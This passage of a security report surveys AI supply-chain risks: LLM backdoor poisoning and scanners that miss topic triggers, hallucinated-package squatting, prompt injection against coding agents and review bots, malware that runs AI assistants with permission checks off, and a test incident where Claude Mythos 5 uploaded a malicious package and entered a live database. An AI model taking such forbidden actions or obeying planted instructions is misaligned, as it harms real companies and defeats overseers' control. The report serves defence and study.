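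Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. That allows over 10²² triggers of five tokens, so even a million test questions would cover almost none of them. General ability tests are not much help either. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that the average scores of backdoored models stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean ones. Scores on one test of truthfulness shifted by as much as 10%, but a defender would need to know the clean model's score to notice the change.

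### How much poisoned data does it take?

An attacker can plant a backdoor by training an existing model further and uploading the result. The attacker can also put poisoned documents on the web and wait for an honest developer to collect them as training data. Earlier research assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

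Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the larger ones generally received more training data. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after seeing the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

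The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1%, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

These results show that planting a backdoor can take little effort, but not that an attacker could do serious damage this way. Writing gibberish is nearly harmless, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure during training. The largest model was small by current standards. The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They did not check whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that models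 normally receive before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

To test a more dangerous behaviour, the team trained finished models further on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, so that the models would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result may be more relevant to someone downloading a model, because people who adapt and share models routinely do this kind of training.

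### Can defenders find a backdoor?

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces some of its poisoned training examples.
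2. It searches the results for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate piece in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the question, give a more predictable answer and abandon its usual one. The scanner combines these signs into a score and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate and reports a backdoor if they differ enough.

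The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned a fixed reply and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On a site with millions of models, even a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms. When the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in step 2 or ranked it outside the top ten in step 3.

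The method also requires defenders to know what kind of behaviour they are looking for. Step 4 used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a defender worried about a different behaviour would have to design a new test. The researchers concentrated on fixed trigger phrases and acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft adds that the scanner cannot examine models available only through an online service.

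A trigger can also be a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind step 1 on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the complete Microsoft scanner, but if step 1 yields almost nothing, the later steps have little to analyze.

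Hughes and colleagues built a larger test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates, which a defender could not do. Without that step, the list would probably still include a trigger that was a single common word, but it would not include a longer phrase.

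Methods that build a trigger step by step did worse. They never found the real trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could separate most jailbreaks from real triggers by measuring how each input affected the parts of the model that control the behaviour, but they still concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor. The stealthiest backdoor in their collection made a model speak badly of a particular person whenever that person was mentioned, so there was no unusual word to search for.

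*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a method for defenders who have no access to a model's weights. The defender feeds the model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, and the text drifts towards whatever the model last trained on. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of the detections were correct. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of 120 pairs of prompt and model. Six models are too few to tell how well the method would work on a public site.

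Defenders have a reasonable chance of finding a short, fixed trigger if they know what behaviour to look for, but much less chance of finding one that depends on a topic or situation.

Attackers have already used malicious code in model files, as in the fake Qwen2 model and the GGUF campaigns. Researchers planted all the weight backdoors described here, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal using one. That is weak evidence that criminals don't use them, since a good backdoor would be hard to notice, but criminals who want credentials have little reason to use one while malicious pickle files still work. The clinic firm should guard against malicious code first, by choosing safetensors, leaving *trust_remote_code* off and loading unfamiliar models on a machine that holds no keys.

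### What a signature proves

A developer can sign a model much like other software, by signing a list of the hashes of its files. The signature likewise proves who released the files and that nobody has changed them since.

Signing models makes impersonation harder. The fake Qwen2 model could not have carried a valid signature from Qwen's developers, although that helps only users who check for one.

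As with other software, a valid signature is not evidence that a model is safe. The attacker behind the GGUF models with the attached program could have signed every version with their own key. A developer who had unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents would still sign the backdoored model.

The signature also has to cover more than the weights, or an attacker can still change the chat template or the Python code beside them. Many people download a version that a volunteer has compressed or converted to GGUF. The original developer's signature does not match that version, so these users have to trust the volunteer as well.

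## How do AI coding agents install malicious packages?

A developer who types an install command sees the package's name and may notice a misspelling or an unfamiliar source. But if the clinic firm asks a coding agent to add appointment reminders, the agent may choose a package, install it and write code that uses it before anyone reads the name. Agents routinely change which packages a project uses. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counts 53,277 such changes in 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents.

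An agent can end up with malicious code in four main ways, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Route | Where the bad name comes from | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slopsquatting | The model invents a package | Measured rates, and one invented name that someone later registered with malware |
| Squatted repositories and add-ons | The model guesses the wrong owner or name | Researchers' attacks on working agents |
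| Faulty instructions | A setup guide or website | Harmless test packages that ran inside real companies |
| Bait packages | An attacker publishes and promotes a real package | A malicious dependency in a real project |

### How slopsquatting works

Language models write code by predicting likely text, so they sometimes produce a package name that sounds right but belongs to no package. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, give the example of *numpyfast*, which sounds like a faster version of the numerical package *numpy*. Normally the install command would just fail. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes how an attacker can exploit the mistake:

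1. The attacker asks several models thousands of programming questions and collects the package names that no registry contains.
2. The attacker registers some of those names and uploads malware under them. Registration is free, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews first-time uploads.
3. A developer elsewhere gives an agent a similar task, and the model produces one of the same names.
4. The package manager finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package, which runs with the agent's permissions.

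Churilov estimates that the first step would cost about $1,160 in model fees for roughly 200,000 answers. It works only if models repeat their mistakes, and five models from four companies all invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name.

Typosquatting, an older trick, imitates the spelling of a real package, such as *tranformers* for *transformers*, and relies on someone mistyping. An invented name doesn't have to resemble a real one, so comparing it with a list of popular packages may reveal nothing. Still, 54 of the 104 shared names are one character away from a registered package, though some of those matches must be coincidence because there are about five million names on npm and PyPI.

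### How often do models invent packages?

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large estimate of how often models recommend nonexistent packages at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on Python and JavaScript programming questions. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The models produced 576,000 code samples. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages recommended in the study did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different package names. The 19.7% figure is an average, and the rates for open and commercial models differed widely.

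Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Models | Share of suggested packages that did not exist |
|---|---|
| Open models in the earlier study, average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models in the earlier study, average | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best in the earlier study | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
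| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial ones. But the best commercial rate has barely changed, even though models have become much better at programming.

These rates depend on how researchers count. A Python package can have one name for installing and another for use in code. For example, developers install *opencv-python* but write "import cv2". Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import names as invented. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and cut the list of shared names from 127 to 104.

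Small models that people run on their own computers may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B. For 28.7% of them, their detector still flagged a package after the model's second try. But they designed 105 of the prompts to provoke mistakes. The rate was zero for routine data-engineering tasks and 73% for the most provocative group.

These figures don't measure how often coding agents install invented packages, because the models in both studies answered from memory, whereas an agent can consult a registry. Stronger models have also come out since April. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) searched a month of records from their own agents and found 121 install commands naming 34 packages. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it belonged to Schipper's unpublished program. One developer's records can't establish a general rate, but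 they suggest that an agent doing ordinary work invents packages less often than the question-and-answer tests imply.

Sharma and colleagues found a likely reason. They gave two current agents, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenCode (using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), 60 programming tasks that did not mention any packages. For JavaScript and Python, the agents mostly added packages with commands that look up the latest release. The researchers measured outdated versions, not invented package names. Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%.

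GitHub Actions has no such install command, and both agents wrote its version tags from memory in every run. They used movable tags such as "v4", the kind TeamPCP exploited in the Trivy attack. An agent can therefore choose a genuine component and still leave the pipeline open to a later attack.

### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

The usual advice is to look up a package in the registry before installing it. If it isn't there, the model probably made it up. Sharma and colleagues built this check into YUL, a tool that blocks an agent from adding nonexistent packages. In one test, they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent complied, and YUL blocked the change.

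Looking up a package name in the registry keeps an invented name out of the project's files, where it could cause an infection if an attacker registered it later. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the check passes, because the lookup shows only that the name is registered.

Raj and Sahu tried to close this gap with a second stage, which examines details such as how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a GitHub page. Across all their runs, the detector flagged 179 suggestions, and 90 of them, about half, were for names already on PyPI. That share probably overstates how often invented names are already taken, because the detector collected names from import statements as well as install commands. Of the 90 flags, 54 concerned just six names, including *pil* and *faiss*, that are correct in an import statement. Many of those flags may have been false alarms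 about working code.

The main danger is that an agent will use a correct import name as the package name in an install command. Schipper gives the example of code that extracts tables from PDFs, which imports *tabula* but needs the package *tabula-py*. PyPI also has an unrelated package called *tabula*, a text formatter last updated in 2012. It isn't malicious, but an agent that installed it would have run a stranger's code, even after checking that the package exists.

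The check can also raise false alarms. Code for Ember, a web framework, correctly uses the name *@ember/service*, but npm has no separate package by that name because its code comes with another package.

### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented package names, or about 1%, were registered within roughly six months. npm removed one of these packages as malware. Nobody inspected the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The list of names shared by all five models was accidentally public for most of that time. Registrations showed no detectable rise, but the test was too small to detect anything short of a large increase.

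The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Those packages may have been ordinary lookalikes, so they are not proof of earlier slopsquatting.

Daily Security Review's *PhantomRaven Campaign Exploits AI Package Suggestions to Get into Developer Systems* covers 126 malicious npm packages from 2025 with more than 86,000 downloads. It links them to slopsquatting but also says that many impersonated real tools, including some from GitLab and Apache. The download count does not measure how many people or agents installed a package because a model suggested it.

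### The August 2026 npm campaign

A larger campaign, known as WEL1DROPPER or Flooding Dropper, hit npm in early August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counts 788 packages. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 "components", and Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 865 "artifacts" from 789 packages. The two higher counts probably include several versions of some packages.

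The attacker used many disposable accounts and published only a few packages from each, so removing one account took down only a few packages. OpenSourceMalware found no install script in the packages. The malware ran when a program loaded the package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it, although Sonatype says the code could also run at installation. The malware identified the operating system, downloaded a matching program from one of three servers and started it in the background. If it could not reach those servers, it fetched the program in pieces through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. OpenSourceMalware describes the downloaded program as a remote-control tool and data stealer.

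The evidence that AI models invented the names is weak. OpenSourceMalware calls the campaign slopsquatting in its headline, but its analysis says only that the names "appear" to be either AI-invented or randomly generated. The headline *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) presents the AI link as fact. Sonatype does not mention AI models. It found that the attacker had built many names by combining recurring terms such as *bigops* and *bnpl*, which normally stands for "buy now, pay later". One package was called *dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery*, a name that a model seems unlikely to suggest to many different developers.

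Dependency confusion seems to explain the campaign better. In this kind of attack, someone learns or guesses the name of a company's private package and publishes a public package under the same name, often with a higher version number. A badly configured package manager then fetches the public one. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as dependency confusion. SafeDep (2026) found Moika packages that imitated Russian companies' software, including the payment widget of Sberbank, a large bank. The August packages had payment-related names and unusually high version numbers, often starting with 35, and their macOS malware contained the web addresses of Russian financial companies.

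A researcher could test whether the names came from AI by asking popular models programming questions and checking whether the same names appeared. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype describes such a test, and neither reports that a coding agent installed any of the packages.

### When an agent downloads the wrong repository

Agents also download whole code repositories and add-ons, and models can get those names wrong too. A GitHub address includes the project's owner as well as its name, but users often give only the name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues asked six models for the command to download 15 well-known projects, 100 times for each project (*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, 2026). The models got the address wrong 0.9% of the time for the five projects from 2013 to 2018 and 92.4% of the time for the ten from 2025, probably because most of the 2025 projects were too new to be in their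 training data.

In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the owner's name was available for anyone to register. Many answers repeated the project's name as the owner's name, so an attacker could guess the address without testing any model. The researchers call this attack "HalluSquatting".

In tests with the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93% of the project addresses were correct when the agent searched the web first, compared with 1% when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. When the user wrote "clone" and a project's name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched, while Gemini 3 Flash almost always did. When the user asked the agent to print the download command instead, the pattern was largely reversed. Newer models will know about the ten projects from 2025, but some projects will always be too new for their training data, so reliable searching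 should help more than retraining.

The researchers then registered one of the wrong addresses and added instructions for the agent to run a mock credential-theft script or misuse its tools. The attack succeeded in 20–65% of trials, depending on the coding assistant. With similar fake add-ons, it succeeded in 40–100% of trials on OpenClaw and two related agents. These were controlled demonstrations, and the criminal "botnet" in the paper's title is a prediction.

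### Instructions that name the wrong package

An agent can also install a bad package because the instructions it follows are wrong. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) planted attacks in the setup files of small Python projects and asked agents to install everything the projects needed. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model run commands.

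Every combination caught obvious misspellings in at least 29 of 30 runs. Missing punctuation was harder to catch. When the instructions named *azurecore* instead of *azure-core*, or made a similar change to another package's name, Claude Opus 4.8 caught all 30 cases, but Cursor's agent installed the wrong package in 28 of 30. Most combinations also accepted packages from an untrusted registry. Many companies run private registries, so an instruction to use an unfamiliar one can look routine.

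The harness mattered as much as the model. On the same project, Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted registry in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. On a different attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI. A company cannot judge an agent's safety from the model's name alone. In 68 of the 91 runs where agents installed a package with the wrong name, they flagged the name only after installing it, when malware could already have run.

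Mistakes like these also occur on real websites. Many sites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI systems and lists its important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up checked 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found that files on 120 of the sites pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

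The researchers registered a few of these names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, followed by machines at a few dozen more companies. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

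This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the code ran on real corporate networks, though it did no harm. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* reports that at least one site was pointing visitors to live malware, but that does not prove an agent installed it. Some of the wrong names may have come from AI-written documentation, while others were probably typing errors or abandoned packages. A model that never invented names could still have followed these instructions, and the resulting install could look to a threat hunter like an agent's normal work.

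### The malicious package in an agent's commit

The best-documented case involving real malware is the one Vanderlee and Carrera mention, in which an agent co-wrote a commit to a cryptocurrency project. The security company ReversingLabs discovered it and named the campaign PromptMink. The commit, dated February 28, 2026, lists Claude Opus as a co-author. It added the package *@validate-sdk/v2*, which posed as a data-checking tool but stole secrets that could give attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets. ReversingLabs links the campaign to FAMOUS CHOLLIMA.

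The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malicious package was a dependency of *@solana-launchpad/sdk*, which was presented as a toolkit for the Solana cryptocurrency network. According to longform.social, the project's history shows the commit that added this toolkit. A reviewer who read only the new line in the project's dependency list would not have seen the name of the package that stole the secrets.

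ReversingLabs' researchers concluded that the attackers had written believable documentation to make models more likely to recommend their package. Unlike slopsquatting, this attack did not depend on a model inventing a package name. The case is firm evidence that an agent helped add malware, but the commit does not show whether the agent chose the package or a person asked for it, so the evidence that the documentation persuaded the agent is weaker. Checking that the package existed would not have helped, and a web search might have made things worse by leading the agent to the attackers' documentation.

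## How much do attackers use AI to write and run these attacks?

According to CrowdStrike, attackers who use AI as a tool most often have it generate commands or payloads (the code that does the harm). Both criminals and state-backed groups routinely ask a model for small utility commands once they are inside a victim's system. This ranking of uses does not show what share of attacks involve AI, which is hard to measure because a command leaves the same trace whether a person or a model wrote it.

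Investigators therefore have to infer AI use from other signs. These range from code style, which proves little, to a complete record of what a model did.

### Code that looks machine-written

The Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm in September 2025, shows how weak stylistic evidence of AI use can be. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, judged with "moderate confidence" that a language model had written one of the worm's scripts, citing its comments and emojis. CrowdStrike similarly describes scripts it attributes to language models as having professional comments and code that reconnects automatically when a connection drops.

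Tidy, well-commented code is weak evidence that an attacker used AI, because models learned that style from people. The attacker might be a tidy programmer, or might have copied a well-commented script from a public project. It is just as easy to mistake AI-written code for human work, since anyone can delete the comments. And because so many honest programmers now use AI, even a correct guess about who wrote the code reveals little about the attacker.

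Even if Unit 42 is right, AI did not spread the worm. AWS explains that Shai-Hulud searched each infected machine for npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cloud credentials. When it found an npm token, it published infected updates to the packages that token could access, and the install scripts in those updates infected more machines. None of these steps required an AI model. The first wave hit 180 packages, and a second wave in November produced thousands of malicious packages within days, according to Sonatype's *The Second Coming of Shai-Hulud*.

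Companies that run AI models have better evidence, because they can see what their users ask for. Google's analysts draw on activity in its Gemini model and on investigations of break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that AI was making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May, the group was describing use on an "industrial scale". Google had also found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit. But a provider can see only how its own models are used, and attackers can run open models privately.

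### Fake people and companies

FAMOUS CHOLLIMA sets up fake companies with AI-generated websites and accounts, which CrowdStrike considers the most advanced use of AI among the attackers it tracks. The group accounted for 44% of the technology-sector intrusions CrowdStrike recorded in the year to June 2026, so it constantly needs new identities.

An AI-made website is poor evidence of crime, since many honest start-ups have one. Investigators first have to establish that the company is fake by examining its accounts, its payments or the people behind it. The generated content then helps explain how the group could build a convincing company so cheaply.

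A model could write the patches and friendly messages for many contributors like Jia Tan, the attacker in the XZ Utils case, at the same time. But it could not make a cautious maintainer trust a newcomer any sooner.

### What happened in the Nx attack

When malware sends requests to an AI tool, investigators can find those requests in its code and do not need to infer AI use from its style. In August 2025, attackers used malware of this kind to compromise Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's weekly downloads at 4.6 million and calls the attack one of the first of its kind.

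The break-in itself was conventional. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, that attackers exploited a badly configured GitHub Actions job and stole the project's npm publishing token. The job used *pull_request_target*, the trigger that later exposed Trivy. The token let the attackers publish to npm without going through the normal release process. The malicious versions lacked the signature that links a release to Nx's pipeline, which helped the team recognise them, but npm lets people install unsigned packages.

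The first malicious version appeared on August 26 at about 22:32 UTC, according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025). Strumpflohner says the packages were available for four hours, and Kurmi says just over five. CIRCL's advisory *MAL-2025-41440* (2025) shows that two of them stayed up for almost twelve. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* notes that some developers received the malware without choosing to update, because Nx's editor extension installed it automatically.

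On Linux and macOS, the install script collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It then looked for the command-line AI assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission checks turned off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware published what it collected in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. It also added a command that shut down the computer whenever the victim opened a new terminal window, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025).

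Two days later, the attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* lets readers compare the AI search with the rest of the attack.

| Part of the attack | What did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting tokens and environment variables | Ordinary code in the install script | Most of the 2,000 or more valid secrets that leaked, from over 1,700 users |
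| Searching for other sensitive files | AI assistants on victims' machines | Fewer than 100 valid secrets among more than 20,000 files |
| Exposing private repositories | A script with stolen GitHub tokens | More than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts |

The figures for the AI search come from a sample of more than a thousand victims. Even if the remaining victims lost secrets at the same rate, the AI search would account for less than a tenth of the total.

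The AI search sent files to the attackers in under a quarter of cases. Only about half of the victims had any of the three assistants, and some of those had run out of credit or lacked a working login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on folder access blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

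The attackers seem to have noticed the problem, because they used at least three versions of the request during the attack. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

Why use AI at all, when ordinary code can search for files? Wiz suggests that a plain-language request is flexible and unfamiliar enough to slip past some security tools, at the cost of reliability. But the unfamiliarity could also attract attention. AWS says that abnormal AI prompts were what first alerted its own response team. (Its statement that the attackers compromised no data can apply only to Amazon's systems, given what Wiz found elsewhere.)

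### Was hackerbot-claw really an autonomous agent?

In the Nx attack, people planned the operation and AI did one small part. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the build pipelines of open-source projects. Its profile claimed a much larger role for AI, describing the account as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The profile also asked for cryptocurrency donations, but the account received none.

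Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, who work at Datadog, one of the targets, counted 16 proposed code changes, two issue reports and eight comments in nine repositories in *When an AI agent came knocking*. The attacker ran code in one Datadog pipeline but managed only a harmless commit, because the company's settings protected the main code and kept important secrets out of reach. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, says in one place that the attacker's code ran in at least four projects and in another that it ran in at least six.

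Trivy suffered the worst damage. Within 45 minutes, the attacker used a stolen token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension. This late-February break-in came before TeamPCP's March attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. None of these analyses establishes whether TeamPCP ran hackerbot-claw or took advantage of someone else's work.

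The malicious extension resembled the Nx malware. It tried to start five AI coding tools with their permission checks off and tell them to collect credentials. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) found none of the public repositories that the second version of the extension would have created, perhaps because nobody installed that version in time.

The attacker also planted instructions aimed at the AI systems that two projects used to review or sort contributions. Both projects used Claude, which recognised and refused the instructions every time. However, Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 22% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the projects had also restricted Claude's tools, so Claude could not have changed any files even if it had followed the instructions.

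Robinson (2026) called this an "autonomous attack campaign" in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning to open-source developers. The main evidence is speed. In one case, according to Cohen, the account uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying a project. But a script with a prepared change can be just as fast, so the speed is evidence of automation and not necessarily of AI.

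Cohen also found signs that a person was involved. Someone had started jobs on the account's profile by hand ten times, in sessions that would fit one person's working hours in the Americas. Half an hour after the Trivy theft, the account began updating its public profile less often, which looks like a decision to attract less attention. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and the strategy, while a language model wrote the code and handled the quick retries, which would make the "autonomous agent" partly a cover story.

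BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* adds to the evidence that a person was behind the attacks. A throwaway account with that name attacked Trivy about 27 hours before hackerbot-claw took over the repository, and BoostSecurity thinks it probably captured the token then. A month earlier, the account had tried the same kind of attack on what seems to have been a training repository. One of Trivy's maintainers examined the audit logs and believes the same attacker was likely behind both accounts. If BoostSecurity is right about the token, the most damaging theft in the campaign may have happened before the supposed agent appeared.

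Anthropic's records could show whether Claude did the work, but none of these analyses cites them. Such records would not necessarily settle how autonomous the attack was, because an AI system can perform most of the actions in an attack while a person does most of the work that makes it possible. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage operation against about 30 targets, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* covered doubts about that claim. Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that people had built the framework that directed Claude, and that building it was the hardest part.

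### Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package

The best evidence of a model planning and carrying out a package attack without human guidance comes from a security test that went wrong. Anthropic disclosed the incident in July 2026 and reassessed it in September. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have.

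Mythos 5 read in the exercise materials that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, so the model decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the target to install it. The plan resembles slopsquatting, except that the name came from a document rather than from a model's mistake.

Mythos 5 settled on this plan within its first 70 actions but did not publish a package until about action 1,400. It spent most of that time trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's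 live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

Anthropic first described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and found two faults in Claude's behaviour: biased reasoning, because Claude explained away signs that the internet was real, and recklessness, because it pursued its task even when that could cause harm.

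Several experiments support this judgement. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies labelled 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems, whereas the model clearly recognised only about 1% as real during the incident. At one point the model wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply chain attack and "not okay", then decided it was probably in a simulation.

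Anthropic also replayed the session from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, much as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. These results make it hard to attribute the whole incident to an honest misunderstanding.

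Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is assessing its own product and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

This is strong evidence of what a model can do, but not of how criminals are using AI, because Anthropic had instructed the model to attack something and removed its usual safeguards. Security companies' scanners and PyPI dealt with the package quickly, as they would with one from a human attacker.

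### Speed, scale and skill

Shai-Hulud is evidence that attackers don't need AI to work quickly or at large scale. It spread to 180 packages in its first wave by repeating the same procedure, and the Nx attackers exposed thousands of private repositories with a simple script. The AI-driven Hackerbot-claw reached nine repositories. When every target works the same way, as npm tokens do, an ordinary program costs less to run than a model and won't refuse the task as a model might.

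AI helps attackers more when the targets differ. Every build pipeline has its own mistakes, and Sharma found that hackerbot-claw tried to run the same payload in each project but adapted its method to the target. Without AI, a person would have to study each project or write a program that anticipated every variation. Hamsen and colleagues conclude that agents make experimentation easier, so an attacker can tolerate many failures for each success.

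CrowdStrike says that AI raises the "capability floor", meaning that less skilled attackers can now produce fairly robust scripts, sometimes with ways to avoid detection. The supply chain cases show less sign of exceptional skill. BoostSecurity had found Trivy's weakness in November 2025, three months before the attack, and says its free scanner would have found it too. Hackerbot-claw's operator only needed to exploit a known kind of mistake before someone fixed it.

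The Nx and hackerbot-claw results may already be a poor guide to current models. The Nx attackers had to use whatever assistants their victims had installed in the summer of 2025, and hackerbot-claw named a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. A newer assistant would probably search a victim's files more competently, but it might also refuse more often, so it is unclear whether the Nx attackers would do better today.

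## Why do scanners and reviewers miss malicious packages?

Attackers can succeed without exceptional skill partly because registries check little before publishing a package. Developers uploaded 3.9 million new files to PyPI in 2025, more than 10,000 a day. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety employee, helped by a few volunteers. It therefore depends on outside researchers to scan packages and report malware (PyPI, 2026). These researchers can't read everything either, so programs do most of the inspecting and people mainly review what the programs flag.

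### Three ways to inspect a package

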